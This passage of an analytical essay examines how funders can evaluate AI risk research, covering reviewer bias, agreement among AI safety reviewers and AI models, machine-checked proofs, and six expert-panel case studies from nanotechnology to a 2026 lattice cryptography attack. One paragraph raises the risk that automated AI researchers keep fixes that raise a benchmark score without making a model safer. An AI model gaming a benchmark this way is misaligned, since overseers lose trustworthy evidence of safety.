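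Good applicants get more citations, so a simple comparison would confuse favouritism with merit. To separate the two, Li relied on NIH committees having both permanent and temporary members, who are similarly qualified as scientists but not equally influential. She compared applicants at the same meeting who had been cited by the same total number of members, but by different numbers of permanent members. To measure the quality of rejected applications as well as funded ones, she matched applications to later papers and counted the papers' citations. She could do this because many applicants had nearly finished the work before applying and published it even if they were rejected.

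Each additional permanent member who had cited the applicant raised the chance of funding by 3.1%, about as much as a quarter of a standard deviation increase in quality. Reviewers were therefore biased towards work close to their own. But they also judged that work more accurately. By Li's measure, the link between quality and success was more than 50% stronger when at least one permanent member's work was close to the applicant's.

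The published version of Li's paper, *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (2017), concludes that the benefits of expertise "weakly dominate" the harms of bias. The American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017) reports her estimate that excluding close reviewers would lower the quality of funded projects by about 3%. This is some evidence for review by insiders, but a funder with a serious reason to fear bias might accept so small a loss. The less closely connected reviewers in Li's comparison were still biomedical scientists on the same committee, so sending the work to another discipline could lower quality much more.

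Citations would be a less trustworthy measure of quality in AI risk research than in biomedical research. Biomedical papers get citations from a huge profession, while work on agent foundations gets them mostly from people who already think it matters. If the field were working on the wrong problems, its members would still cite one another's papers about them.

Reviewers' bias towards their own field does less harm when they compare only projects within that field. Suppose insiders score every AI risk project two points too high. They will give two projects worth 6 and 4 scores of 8 and 6, and still rank them correctly. But if they also score a pandemic project worth 5, and score it accurately, they will rank it last when it should come second. A funder can therefore rely on insiders more when dividing a fixed AI safety budget than when deciding how large that budget should be.

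### Ten minutes per proposal

The best measurement of reviewers inside the field comes from TASTE, a test by Baig and colleagues. Before any discussion, two experienced AI safety researchers preferred the same proposal 53% of the time. That corresponds to a single-reviewer reliability of about 0.09, almost the same as the 0.08 for the NIH's similar proposals.

Baig and colleagues started with 93 real proposals written for Anthropic's fellowship programme. They had Claude Opus 4.6, an AI model, work out research questions that might have led to those proposals. They then added some questions of their own and had the model write 135 new proposals in response. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety scored the new proposals. Four people read each set of three, first alone and then in pairs that discussed their differences and revised their scores.

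Discussion alone did not increase overall agreement with the researchers in the other pair, which was 53% before the discussions and 49% afterwards. Agreement rose only for judgements about which the researcher felt strongly confident, from 59% to 68%. The NIH panels showed much the same pattern. People who talked to each other moved closer together, but not closer to people outside the conversation.

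For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept the 92 pairs of proposals that one researcher had scored at least two points apart on a five-point scale, with strong confidence about both. They treated that researcher's preference as the correct answer, and other researchers agreed with it an estimated 77% of the time. A more common measure of agreement, which covers only 50 of the pairs, gives 83%. Both figures come from pairs that at least one person found clear, so neither shows how often insiders would agree about a proposal that had not been selected this way.

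The test's design probably also lowered agreement. The model had already discarded many weaker drafts, so the remaining proposals would have been similar in quality. A commenter on the post by Baig and colleagues calculated that the researchers had only about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion. The 53% is therefore evidence about quick reviews, and a week's reading might produce higher agreement.

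Recordings of the discussions show why people disagreed:

| Main cause | Share of disagreements |
|---|---|
| Different expectations, such as how well a technique will generalise | 23% |
| Different weight on importance, novelty and chance of success | 21% |
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% |
| One researcher did not know of earlier work | 9% |
| Both found the text confusing | 6% |
| Unclear how far proposals answered the question | 5% |
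| Other | 19% |

A specialist from a neighbouring discipline could help identify the missing earlier work, and anyone can correct a misreading. But the largest category is forecasts about techniques and future AI systems, where an outsider has no obvious advantage.

AI models might provide extra reviews at little cost, but the best model in the August test, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' preferences only 60% of the time, and the others scored between about 41% and a little above 50%. With only 92 pairs, chance can easily move a score by ten points. Fable 5 rose from 48% to 60% with more reasoning effort. Models also tended to favor proposals for answering the question they came from, despite instructions not to. Hiding the question raised their scores by 17 points on the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same one.

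A perfect score would show only that a model shared the strongest opinions of ten AI safety researchers, not that it would be a good outside reviewer. Nobody has carried out the 135 proposals to find out which ones work, so an outsider who disagreed with the answers could be either ignorant or right.

### Proofs that a computer has checked

Funders can now often check whether a mathematical result is correct without relying on a reviewer. In a proof assistant such as Lean, an author writes a theorem and its proof in a formal language, and a small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the definitions, the axioms and earlier results. The check is the same whoever wrote the proof, so whether reviewers are insiders or outsiders no longer matters for judging correctness. Writing such proofs used to take specialists months or years, but AI systems now write many of them,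 including proofs of new results.

One of the 2016 reviewers found that MIRI's online-learning proof applied a bound to a random number when the bound held only for a number fixed in advance. Lean, a program that checks proofs, would have rejected that step. With the proof already checked, the reviewer could have spent the time on questions software can't settle, such as whether the problem was worth solving.

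Lean's kernel checks the theorem as the author wrote it, which may differ from the claim in the paper's summary. For example, Lean's natural numbers have no negatives, so 3 − 5 comes out as 0. Suppose a researcher wants to prove that an AI agent never overspends, and writes that the budget minus the spending is never below zero. With natural numbers, this is true of every agent, including one that spends a million dollars from a $10 budget, so the proof would pass without showing that the agent stays within its budget.

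A theorem can also be empty because nothing satisfies its conditions. If no possible program meets the definition of a "trustworthy agent", you can prove that all trustworthy agents are harmless, but also that they are all deadly. Or a proof may rest on an assumption that readers would question. For example, MIRI's theorem-proving paper needed infinite sets that ordinary set theory cannot prove exist. Lean can list the axioms a proof depends on, but a person has to decide whether to accept them.

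Human reviewers should therefore spend their time on the definitions and the statement of the theorem, which may fill two pages when the proof fills fifty. They can ask the author for two short extra proofs, one that a simple, obviously safe program meets the definition of safety and one that an obviously dangerous program fails it. In the budget example, the second proof would be impossible, which would reveal the mistake at once. A logician with no opinion about AI risk could do this part of the review well. Whether a program that meets the definition would be safe in the world is a question about relevance, which Lean cannot check.

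Machine checking also makes a theorem's difficulty weaker evidence of researchers' ability. In 2016, proving a hard theorem suggested that the researchers were capable. If an AI system found the proof overnight, a funder learns much less about the researchers from the theorem, and has to look at which theorems they chose to prove and how they defined their terms.

Experiments have no equivalent of the kernel, although some come close. Anthropic has built automated researchers that look for fixes to known failures in an AI model, one failure at a time. It argues that this work is comparatively safe to automate because "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human, decides whether a fix works". But a person chose the benchmark, and the automated researchers try many fixes and keep the ones that score best, so they may find one that raises the score without making the model safer. Reviewers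 should test the fixed model on situations that the benchmark left out.

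## Expert panels on other speculative technical claims

Conference referees and grant committees mostly judge work that resembles work they have seen before. The claim that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe is stranger, so a funder may learn more from panels that judged other strange claims, such as a proposal for factories made of molecules or a fear that a particle accelerator would destroy the Earth.

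### Factories made of molecules

In 1986 the engineer K. Eric Drexler popularised *molecular manufacturing*, the idea that tiny machines could build products by putting reactive molecules exactly where they should go. He later supported it with calculations in a technical book. Richard Smalley, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist, replied that chemistry does not work like that. Nobody had built even a crude version, so both sides argued from theory and intuition, without a decisive experiment.

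The US House of Representatives wanted a study of the idea, including the main obstacles and how long it might take. According to an advocate's account on Nanotechnology Now, the final law instead asked about "molecular self-assembly", a much more limited technology with a confusingly similar name. The head of an industry group defended the change by dismissing "futuristic sci-fi notions".

The job went to a committee of the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science. Its report, *A Matter of Size* (2006), lists 23 committee members, including materials scientists, company executives, a business professor and a lawyer. One was Peter Diamandis, who also sat on the board of the Foresight Institute, the main group promoting Drexler's idea. The committee chose to consider the broader question that Congress had dropped. It held a workshop on molecular manufacturing,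 where, according to The New Atlantis, outspoken critics gave presentations.

The committee concluded that people could calculate how fast, accurate and efficient such machines might be, but could not reliably predict what they would achieve in practice. It recommended funding experiments to test the theory. The Foresight Institute's *National Academies nanotechnology report calls for experimentation toward molecular manufacturing* called this "quite good" by Washington's standards and guessed that Diamandis had a lot to do with it. Twenty years later, nobody has built a molecular factory.

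Both sides could accept the verdict because it was such weak evidence about who was right. A cautious committee would probably have reached it whether or not the machines were possible. If the chance of this verdict was 90% if the machines were possible and 95% if they weren't, the likelihood ratio was about 0.95, and a donor who had put the probability that they were possible at 30% should have lowered it to 29%.

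The advice about experiments was more useful, because a small demonstration could be worth having even if the larger idea failed. A funder could also ask for small demonstrations from MIRI's agent foundations research, though MIRI would reply that the most important parts have nothing to demonstrate yet.

The committee also had to consider how to develop nanotechnology responsibly. It left out the more futuristic possibilities, such as using nanotechnology to develop artificial intelligence, because it thought assessing them would be "premature and speculative at best". It said it had kept to topics with at least some reliable data. That is a sensible rule for a scientific committee, but a funder worried about an unprecedented danger could pay for a panel like this and get a careful report that doesn't assess that danger.

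### The same experiments, opposite verdicts

For about 20 years, US intelligence agencies funded research on *remote viewing*, the supposed ability to perceive distant things psychically. In a typical laboratory trial, a viewer described a hidden picture, and a judge then ranked five pictures by how well they matched the description. The hidden picture would rank first a fifth of the time by chance.

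In 1995 Congress asked for a review of the psychic experiments. The CIA hired a private research firm, the American Institutes for Research, which recruited the statistician Jessica Utts and the psychologist Ray Hyman. Hyman (1995) explained in *Evaluation of Program on Anomalous Mental Phenomena* that they had to judge the scientific value of work done between 1973 and 1994. When a parapsychology journal later printed Utts's report, an editor's note described her as a leading proponent of psychic research and Hyman as a leading critic.

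Neither Utts nor Hyman thought luck could explain the results, and Hyman said the case for psychic ability seemed better than ever. But in UC Davis' *'Psychic Spying' Research Produces Credible Evidence*, Utts said that by the standards of any other science psychic ability was "scientifically proven", while Hyman said that unexplained statistics were "a far cry from compelling evidence". He suspected that the experiments had flaws nobody had found yet. He also disliked that the programme's chief researcher had often done the judging himself.

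Two people can reason correctly from the same data and still end up this far apart. Imagine a believer and a sceptic who consider three explanations before they see any results. The numbers are invented:

| | Psychic ability | Hidden flaw | Neither | Psychic ability, after the results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believer | 20% | 2% | 78% | 91% |
| Sceptic | 0.01% | 10% | 89.99% | 0.1% |

The results would be very unlikely without either psychic ability or a flaw, so both people rule that out. But a flaw would explain the results as well as psychic ability would, so the results give neither person a reason to change how likely they think one is compared with the other. The believer still thinks psychic ability is ten times as likely as a flaw, and the sceptic still thinks it is a thousand times less likely.

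More experiments of the same kind would not help, because the same flaw could affect all of them. Utts also advised against more experiments designed as proof, but because she thought there was little more to offer anyone who rejected the existing data. Results from a better design could persuade the sceptic in the table, though. If a flaw had only a 1% chance of producing a positive result, and psychic ability was certain to produce one, a single success would raise the sceptic's belief from 0.1% to 9%. A second success, in a laboratory with nothing in common with the first, would raise it to 91%. A funder whose reviewers disagree like this should ask them to design such an experiment together.

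Appointing one advocate and one critic brought out the best arguments on both sides, but anyone who knew their reputations could have guessed their verdicts. The firm's final report, *An Evaluation of Remote Viewing* (Mumford, Rose and Goslin, 1995), also examined how intelligence agencies had used the viewers, and found that their information had never guided an operation. The programme ended that year. Congress could stop funding it without knowing whether anyone was psychic, because the viewers had produced nothing useful in 20 years. Funders of alignment research do not yet have a similar record of practical results to judge by.

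### A black hole under Geneva

Before CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, switched on the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) in 2008, some people feared that its collisions would create a tiny black hole that would swallow the Earth. A safety review in 2003 had dismissed this, partly because Stephen Hawking's theory implies that such a small black hole would evaporate almost immediately. But nobody had ever seen a black hole evaporate. In 2008 five physicists, most of them at CERN, reviewed the risk again.

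The group's argument did not depend on Hawking being right. Cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, have been hitting the Earth for billions of years. The group estimated that these rays have caused about as many collisions of the relevant energy as 100,000 complete LHC programmes would, and the Earth still exists.

This argument has a gap, because a black hole made by a cosmic ray would move so fast that it might pass straight through the planet, while one made by two beams colliding head-on might be slow enough to stay. The physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano therefore looked at white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop even the fast ones. Astronomers can see very old stars of both kinds, which should have disappeared long ago if cosmic rays could make dangerous black holes.

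The group concluded that the collider was safe, and it has run at high energy since 2010 without harming anyone outside it. The reviewers worked in the field they were judging, and most had an obvious interest in seeing the machine run. But they published every step of their reasoning, so a hostile physicist could have looked for mistakes.

According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), physicists never published a probability for a black-hole disaster, but Mangano mentioned figures below 10⁻⁴⁰ in a talk. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) uses the LHC to explain why nobody should take such a number at face value. An expert who calculates a tiny risk is giving the risk assuming the argument is sound, but the theory might be wrong, the model might leave something out, or the arithmetic might contain a mistake.

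Call the disaster X and the statement that the argument is sound A. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not-A) × P(not-A).

Take Mangano's 10⁻⁴⁰ for the first probability. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument has a serious flaw, and a 1 in a million chance of disaster if it does, the second part of the sum is 10⁻³ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻⁹. The first part is so small that it makes no difference. The honest answer is therefore about one in a billion, or 10³¹ times the quoted figure. The next table shows how much this depends on guesses about flaws, along with the expected number of deaths in a world of 8 billion people:

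| Chance that the argument is flawed | Chance of disaster if it is | Overall risk | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁶ | 8,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million | 10⁻⁹ | 8 |
| 1 in a million | 1 in a million | 10⁻¹² | 0.008 |

Physicists can lower these figures by adding a second argument that would fail for different reasons, but not by calculating 10⁻⁴⁰ more precisely. If two independent arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in a million. If a flaw in one makes a flaw in the other 10% likely, perhaps because both rely on the same theory, that chance rises to 1 in 10,000. The argument about old stars was valuable mostly because it did not share the weakness in the argument about the Earth.

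Expert calculations sometimes have serious flaws. In 1954 American physicists tested a hydrogen bomb that they expected to explode with the energy of about 6 million tons of TNT. It exploded with the energy of 15 million tons, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would not contribute.

The absence of a disaster proved the panel right that the machine was safe enough to run, but could not show whether the risk had been one in a billion or 10⁻⁴⁰. A safe outcome was almost certain at either level of risk, so the likelihood ratio between them is very close to 1.

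The formula changes reassuring verdicts about AI more than alarming ones. A panel might conclude that the chance of an AI catastrophe is one in a million. If its reasoning has a 10% chance of being wrong, and the chance of catastrophe would then be 5%, the overall risk is about 0.5%, or 5,000 times the panel's figure. An alarming argument might instead put the chance at 20%. Even if that argument has a 40% chance of being flawed, and the risk would then be only 2%, the overall risk is still about 13%. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), an essay on how to treat warnings of disaster, argues that the usual worry about acting on tiny probabilities hardly applies to AI, because the probabilities people claim are "very far from tiny". A sceptic can reasonably answer that those probabilities are far too high, but must then give reasons that are unlikely to be wrong.

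### Mirror bacteria

Many of the molecules of life could exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, but living things mostly use one form of each. A *mirror bacterium* would be built entirely from the opposite forms. Chemists have made mirror versions of some molecules, which might become long-lasting medicines, and a few researchers hoped to build a whole mirror cell. But immune systems recognise bacteria by the shapes of their molecules, so they might not recognise a mirror bacterium, and many of the organisms that normally keep bacteria in check might be unable to attack it.

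In December 2024, 38 scientists published *Confronting Risks of Mirror Life*, a warning in the journal *Science*, along with a technical report of about 300 pages. They thought a mirror bacterium was at least a decade away, but that one could cause severe and widespread infections. They said nobody should create one unless strong new evidence showed it would be safe, and that funders should refuse to pay for attempts.

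The question spanned several disciplines, and the group included people from most of them, among them immunologists, ecologists, plant scientists and synthetic biologists. Its members included the Nobel laureates Jack Szostak and Gregory Winter, and Craig Venter, a pioneer of genome sequencing. A few, such as Kevin Esvelt and Thomas Inglesby, already worked on preventing biological catastrophes, but most were known for other work.

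The scientists wrote that they had at first doubted that mirror bacteria could pose a major risk. Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota and the paper's first author, had been trying to make a mirror cell herself but changed course after studying the dangers.

Her warning is stronger evidence than one from someone who already worried about such dangers for a living. Suppose a researcher in her position would call for an end to her own project with probability 40% if the danger were real and 2% if it weren't. Her warning then has a likelihood ratio of 20. A specialist in biological catastrophes might call for the project to end with probability 80% if the danger were real and 40% if it weren't, a ratio of only 2. These numbers are made up, but a funder can look for the same thing in AI, where a review from an engineer who builds advanced systems is stronger evidence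 if the engineer ends up wanting to stop.

The weakness is that we see only who signed, not how many specialists read the case and stayed unconvinced. A unanimous paper by 38 people would look the same whether 5 or 50 others had dropped out. Some scientists disagree. Ting Zhu, a leading maker of mirror-image molecules, argued in *Nature* in 2025 that a mirror organism was still a remote prospect and that restrictions might hold back useful research. The group could have made its verdict much more informative by publishing the name and opinion of everyone who had studied the evidence, including those who declined to sign.

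Scientists met in Paris and Manchester in 2025 to discuss where to set limits on mirror life research. If they set limits and everyone respects them, nobody will ever find out whether the warning was correct. A donor can still check the reasons for the warning, which mostly concern how existing immune systems and ecosystems work. Biologists have studied these for a century, so the mirror life group could work out a good deal about an organism that does not exist.

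### A "cannot" that lasted six months

In March 2025 the US National Academies, the parent body of the National Research Council, published the report *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences*. The US government had asked whether AI would make it easier to create dangerous organisms, and what benefits AI might bring to biology. The committee found that AI tools could already design fairly simple things, such as proteins and other molecules, but that no available tool could design a new virus and the data needed to train such a tool did not exist.

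In September 2025, researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, announced that they had made 16 working viruses from complete genomes designed by an AI model. The viruses were *bacteriophages*, which infect bacteria, not people. Some differed enough from any known virus that they might count as new species. A mixture of the new viruses killed bacteria that had become resistant to the natural virus on which the designs were based.

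The committee can fairly say in its defence that it described the tools available in early 2025, and that a bacteriophage modelled on a small, well-studied virus is much simpler than a new virus that infects people. The September result does not show that AI can design such a virus. But many readers would have taken "no tool can design a new virus" to cover the September result, which came six months later, and the committee had not given them a clear test of what would count as new.

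A statement about what AI can't do goes out of date even if it was accurate when written. If there is a 10% chance each month that someone will achieve what the statement rules out, there is a 47% chance that someone will have done it within six months. A panel needs months to read, argue, write and respond to its own reviewers, so its report can easily be out of date before it comes out. A funder should ask the panel to state in advance which result would change its mind, and to say when it will revisit its conclusions. The committee did advise the government to keep watching for new data and new abilities.

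This is also the only one of the six cases in which an expert panel soon proved too calm. The panel was competent and was assessing AI, so its mistake is relevant to anyone who asks a committee how soon AI will do something.

### Two weeks with a new attack

On 16 November 2026 Anthropic privately sent several cryptographers results that an unreleased Claude model had found. The results concerned *lattices*, regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Some lattice problems are so hard to solve that cryptographers use them to protect messages. Two US encryption standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, use lattices with extra algebraic structure, which makes them faster. Governments want organisations to adopt these standards in place of older methods that a large quantum computer could break.

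Claude had found a way for a quantum computer to solve some structured lattice problems much faster than anyone had thought possible, at least when the lattices are very large. By late November, there were false claims on social media that AI had broken RSA, an older encryption method. Meanwhile, 21 cryptographers set up the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG). *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries* (Otto, 2026), published by CyberScoop, noted that the group had not explained how it would choose what to review or whether it had any formal authority. The person who first drew attention to the group worked at Anthropic, but he said the group was independent of the company.

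Anthropic published the results on 30 November, and the panel gave its verdict the same day. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) says the attack does not come close to breaking either standard. Even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, a number with 302 digits, would be far too few to break the smallest versions of the standards. Older attacks need vastly less computation and are still impractical.

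An attack can be a breakthrough in theory and still be useless like this. Its cost grows more slowly than that of older attacks as the lattice gets larger, but starts from a much higher level. In an invented example, the old attack takes 2ⁿ steps and the new one n^(20 log₂ n), where *n* measures the size of the lattice's structured parts:

| *n* | Old attack | New attack |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2²⁵⁶ | 2¹²⁸⁰ |
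| 1,024 | 2¹⁰²⁴ | 2²⁰⁰⁰ |
| 4,096 | 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ | 2²⁸⁸⁰ |
| 65,536 | 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ | 2⁵¹²⁰ |

In this example, the new attack outperforms older ones once *n* reaches a few thousand. ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep *n* at 256 and add security by using more parts rather than a larger *n*. The panel could see this quickly because the claim was exact, the proofs came with a computer check, and its members knew the standards well. It also used AI models to help estimate the attack's cost.

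Other experts agreed on the immediate question. In *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, Ryan (2026) told users of the standards to do nothing for now, but thought it would take weeks or months to work out what the results meant for the standards. Two days later NIST (2026), the agency that sets the standards, said it remained confident in them.

Nobody has answered the harder question, which is whether someone will improve the attack enough to make it dangerous. The panel expected improvements soon but did not know whether they would ever threaten a real system. Anthropic had become somewhat less confident in the standards over the long run, according to Otto (2026), in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention*. Even these specialists, working on mathematics they knew well, could assess the current attack but could not predict how far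 it would improve. Forecasting an AI catastrophe is much more like predicting those improvements than like assessing the current attack.

Several reviewers also had a stake in the outcome, since they had built careers on lattice cryptography and might be expected to defend it. The cr.yp.to blog (2026), which is critical of structured lattices, had already argued that leading researchers claimed stronger guarantees for them than the evidence allowed. But the panel told standards bodies to approve alternatives based on different mathematics, even if they were less efficient. Reviewers protecting their specialty would be less likely to give that advice, which makes the rest of the panel's verdict more believable.

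Forming the panel alarmed people, which was not a problem in the other cases. In *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* (2026), the internet policy specialist Mallory Knodel pointed out that people took the announcement of a calm, expert group as a sign that something terrible had happened. An AI company that suddenly asked eminent outsiders to review a safety problem could cause the same reaction.

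That same week, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that they had separately found other weaknesses, this time in encryption that protects the internet now. They had told the US government but would not publish their methods. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, describes experts trying to guess which systems were affected from hints in official advice and from unnamed sources. Some of these experts were at least as qualified as the CIRG panel, but they couldn't examine the evidence. The secrecy may well have been right, because it would be reckless to publish an attack before people can defend against it. But outside experts reviewing AI safety research have the same problem whenever a company withholds the important results.

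### What the informative verdicts had in common

This section includes these six cases because each has a clear lesson or an outcome. Panels with neither are harder to find and less interesting to write about, so a funder can't use the share of successes here to estimate how often expert panels are right. The cases are more useful for seeing what makes a panel's verdict informative.

| Case | Who judged | What they were judging | Verdict | What followed | How informative |
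|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular manufacturing, 2006 | A mixed committee, mostly outsiders | Whether it could work | Nobody can predict; do experiments | Nobody has built it | Barely |
| Remote viewing, 1995 | One believer and one critic | Whether the effect was real | One yes, one no | The programme ended because it was no use | Barely, except on usefulness |
| LHC, 2008 | Physicists, most of them at CERN | Whether collisions could destroy the Earth | Safe | No disaster | Very, but not about the exact risk |
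| Mirror life, 2024 | 38 scientists from many fields | Whether mirror bacteria would be dangerous | Don't make them | Debate about where to draw the line | Fairly, because some changed their minds |
| AI and biology, 2025 | A National Academies committee | What AI tools could do | Could not design a new virus | AI-designed viruses of bacteria six months later | Briefly |
| Lattice attack, 2026 | 21 cryptographers | Whether two standards were broken | No, but expect improvements | NIST kept its standards | Very, on the narrow question |

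The most informative panels had a precise claim and a lot of established knowledge to test it against. The physicists could use observations of stars, and the cryptographers had a formula and two published standards. The committee on molecular manufacturing had no machine to examine, nor anything closely similar, and more eminent members would not have solved that problem.

Being an outsider mattered less than the debate about AI risk might suggest. The LHC reviewers and many of the cryptographers belonged to the field they were judging, but they were convincing because they showed their reasoning and other people could check it. Outsiders added most in the mirror life case, where the argument crossed several disciplines and required knowledge of immune systems as well as synthetic cells. The argument for AI catastrophe also crosses disciplines, but there is much less established knowledge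 about its most disputed steps.

It also helped when reviewers reached a conclusion against their own interests, as Adamala did. A funder can't arrange that in advance, but can choose some reviewers whose work would suffer if the worrying answer were true and some whose work would suffer if it were false.

A lazy panel that always said "no cause for alarm yet" would have agreed with the experts on the LHC, on AI and biology, and on the lattice attack, and it would never have funded a psychic or a molecular factory. Only the mirror life group reached a conclusion that a lazy panel would not have, and its claim has not yet been confirmed or refuted. So these cases can't show that expert panels recognise a real danger before it arrives, which is the ability a funder of AI risk research most needs from them. To measure that ability, somebody would have to list every speculative danger that panels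 examined over a long period, without first looking at how each one turned out, and then count how many of the real ones the panels caught.
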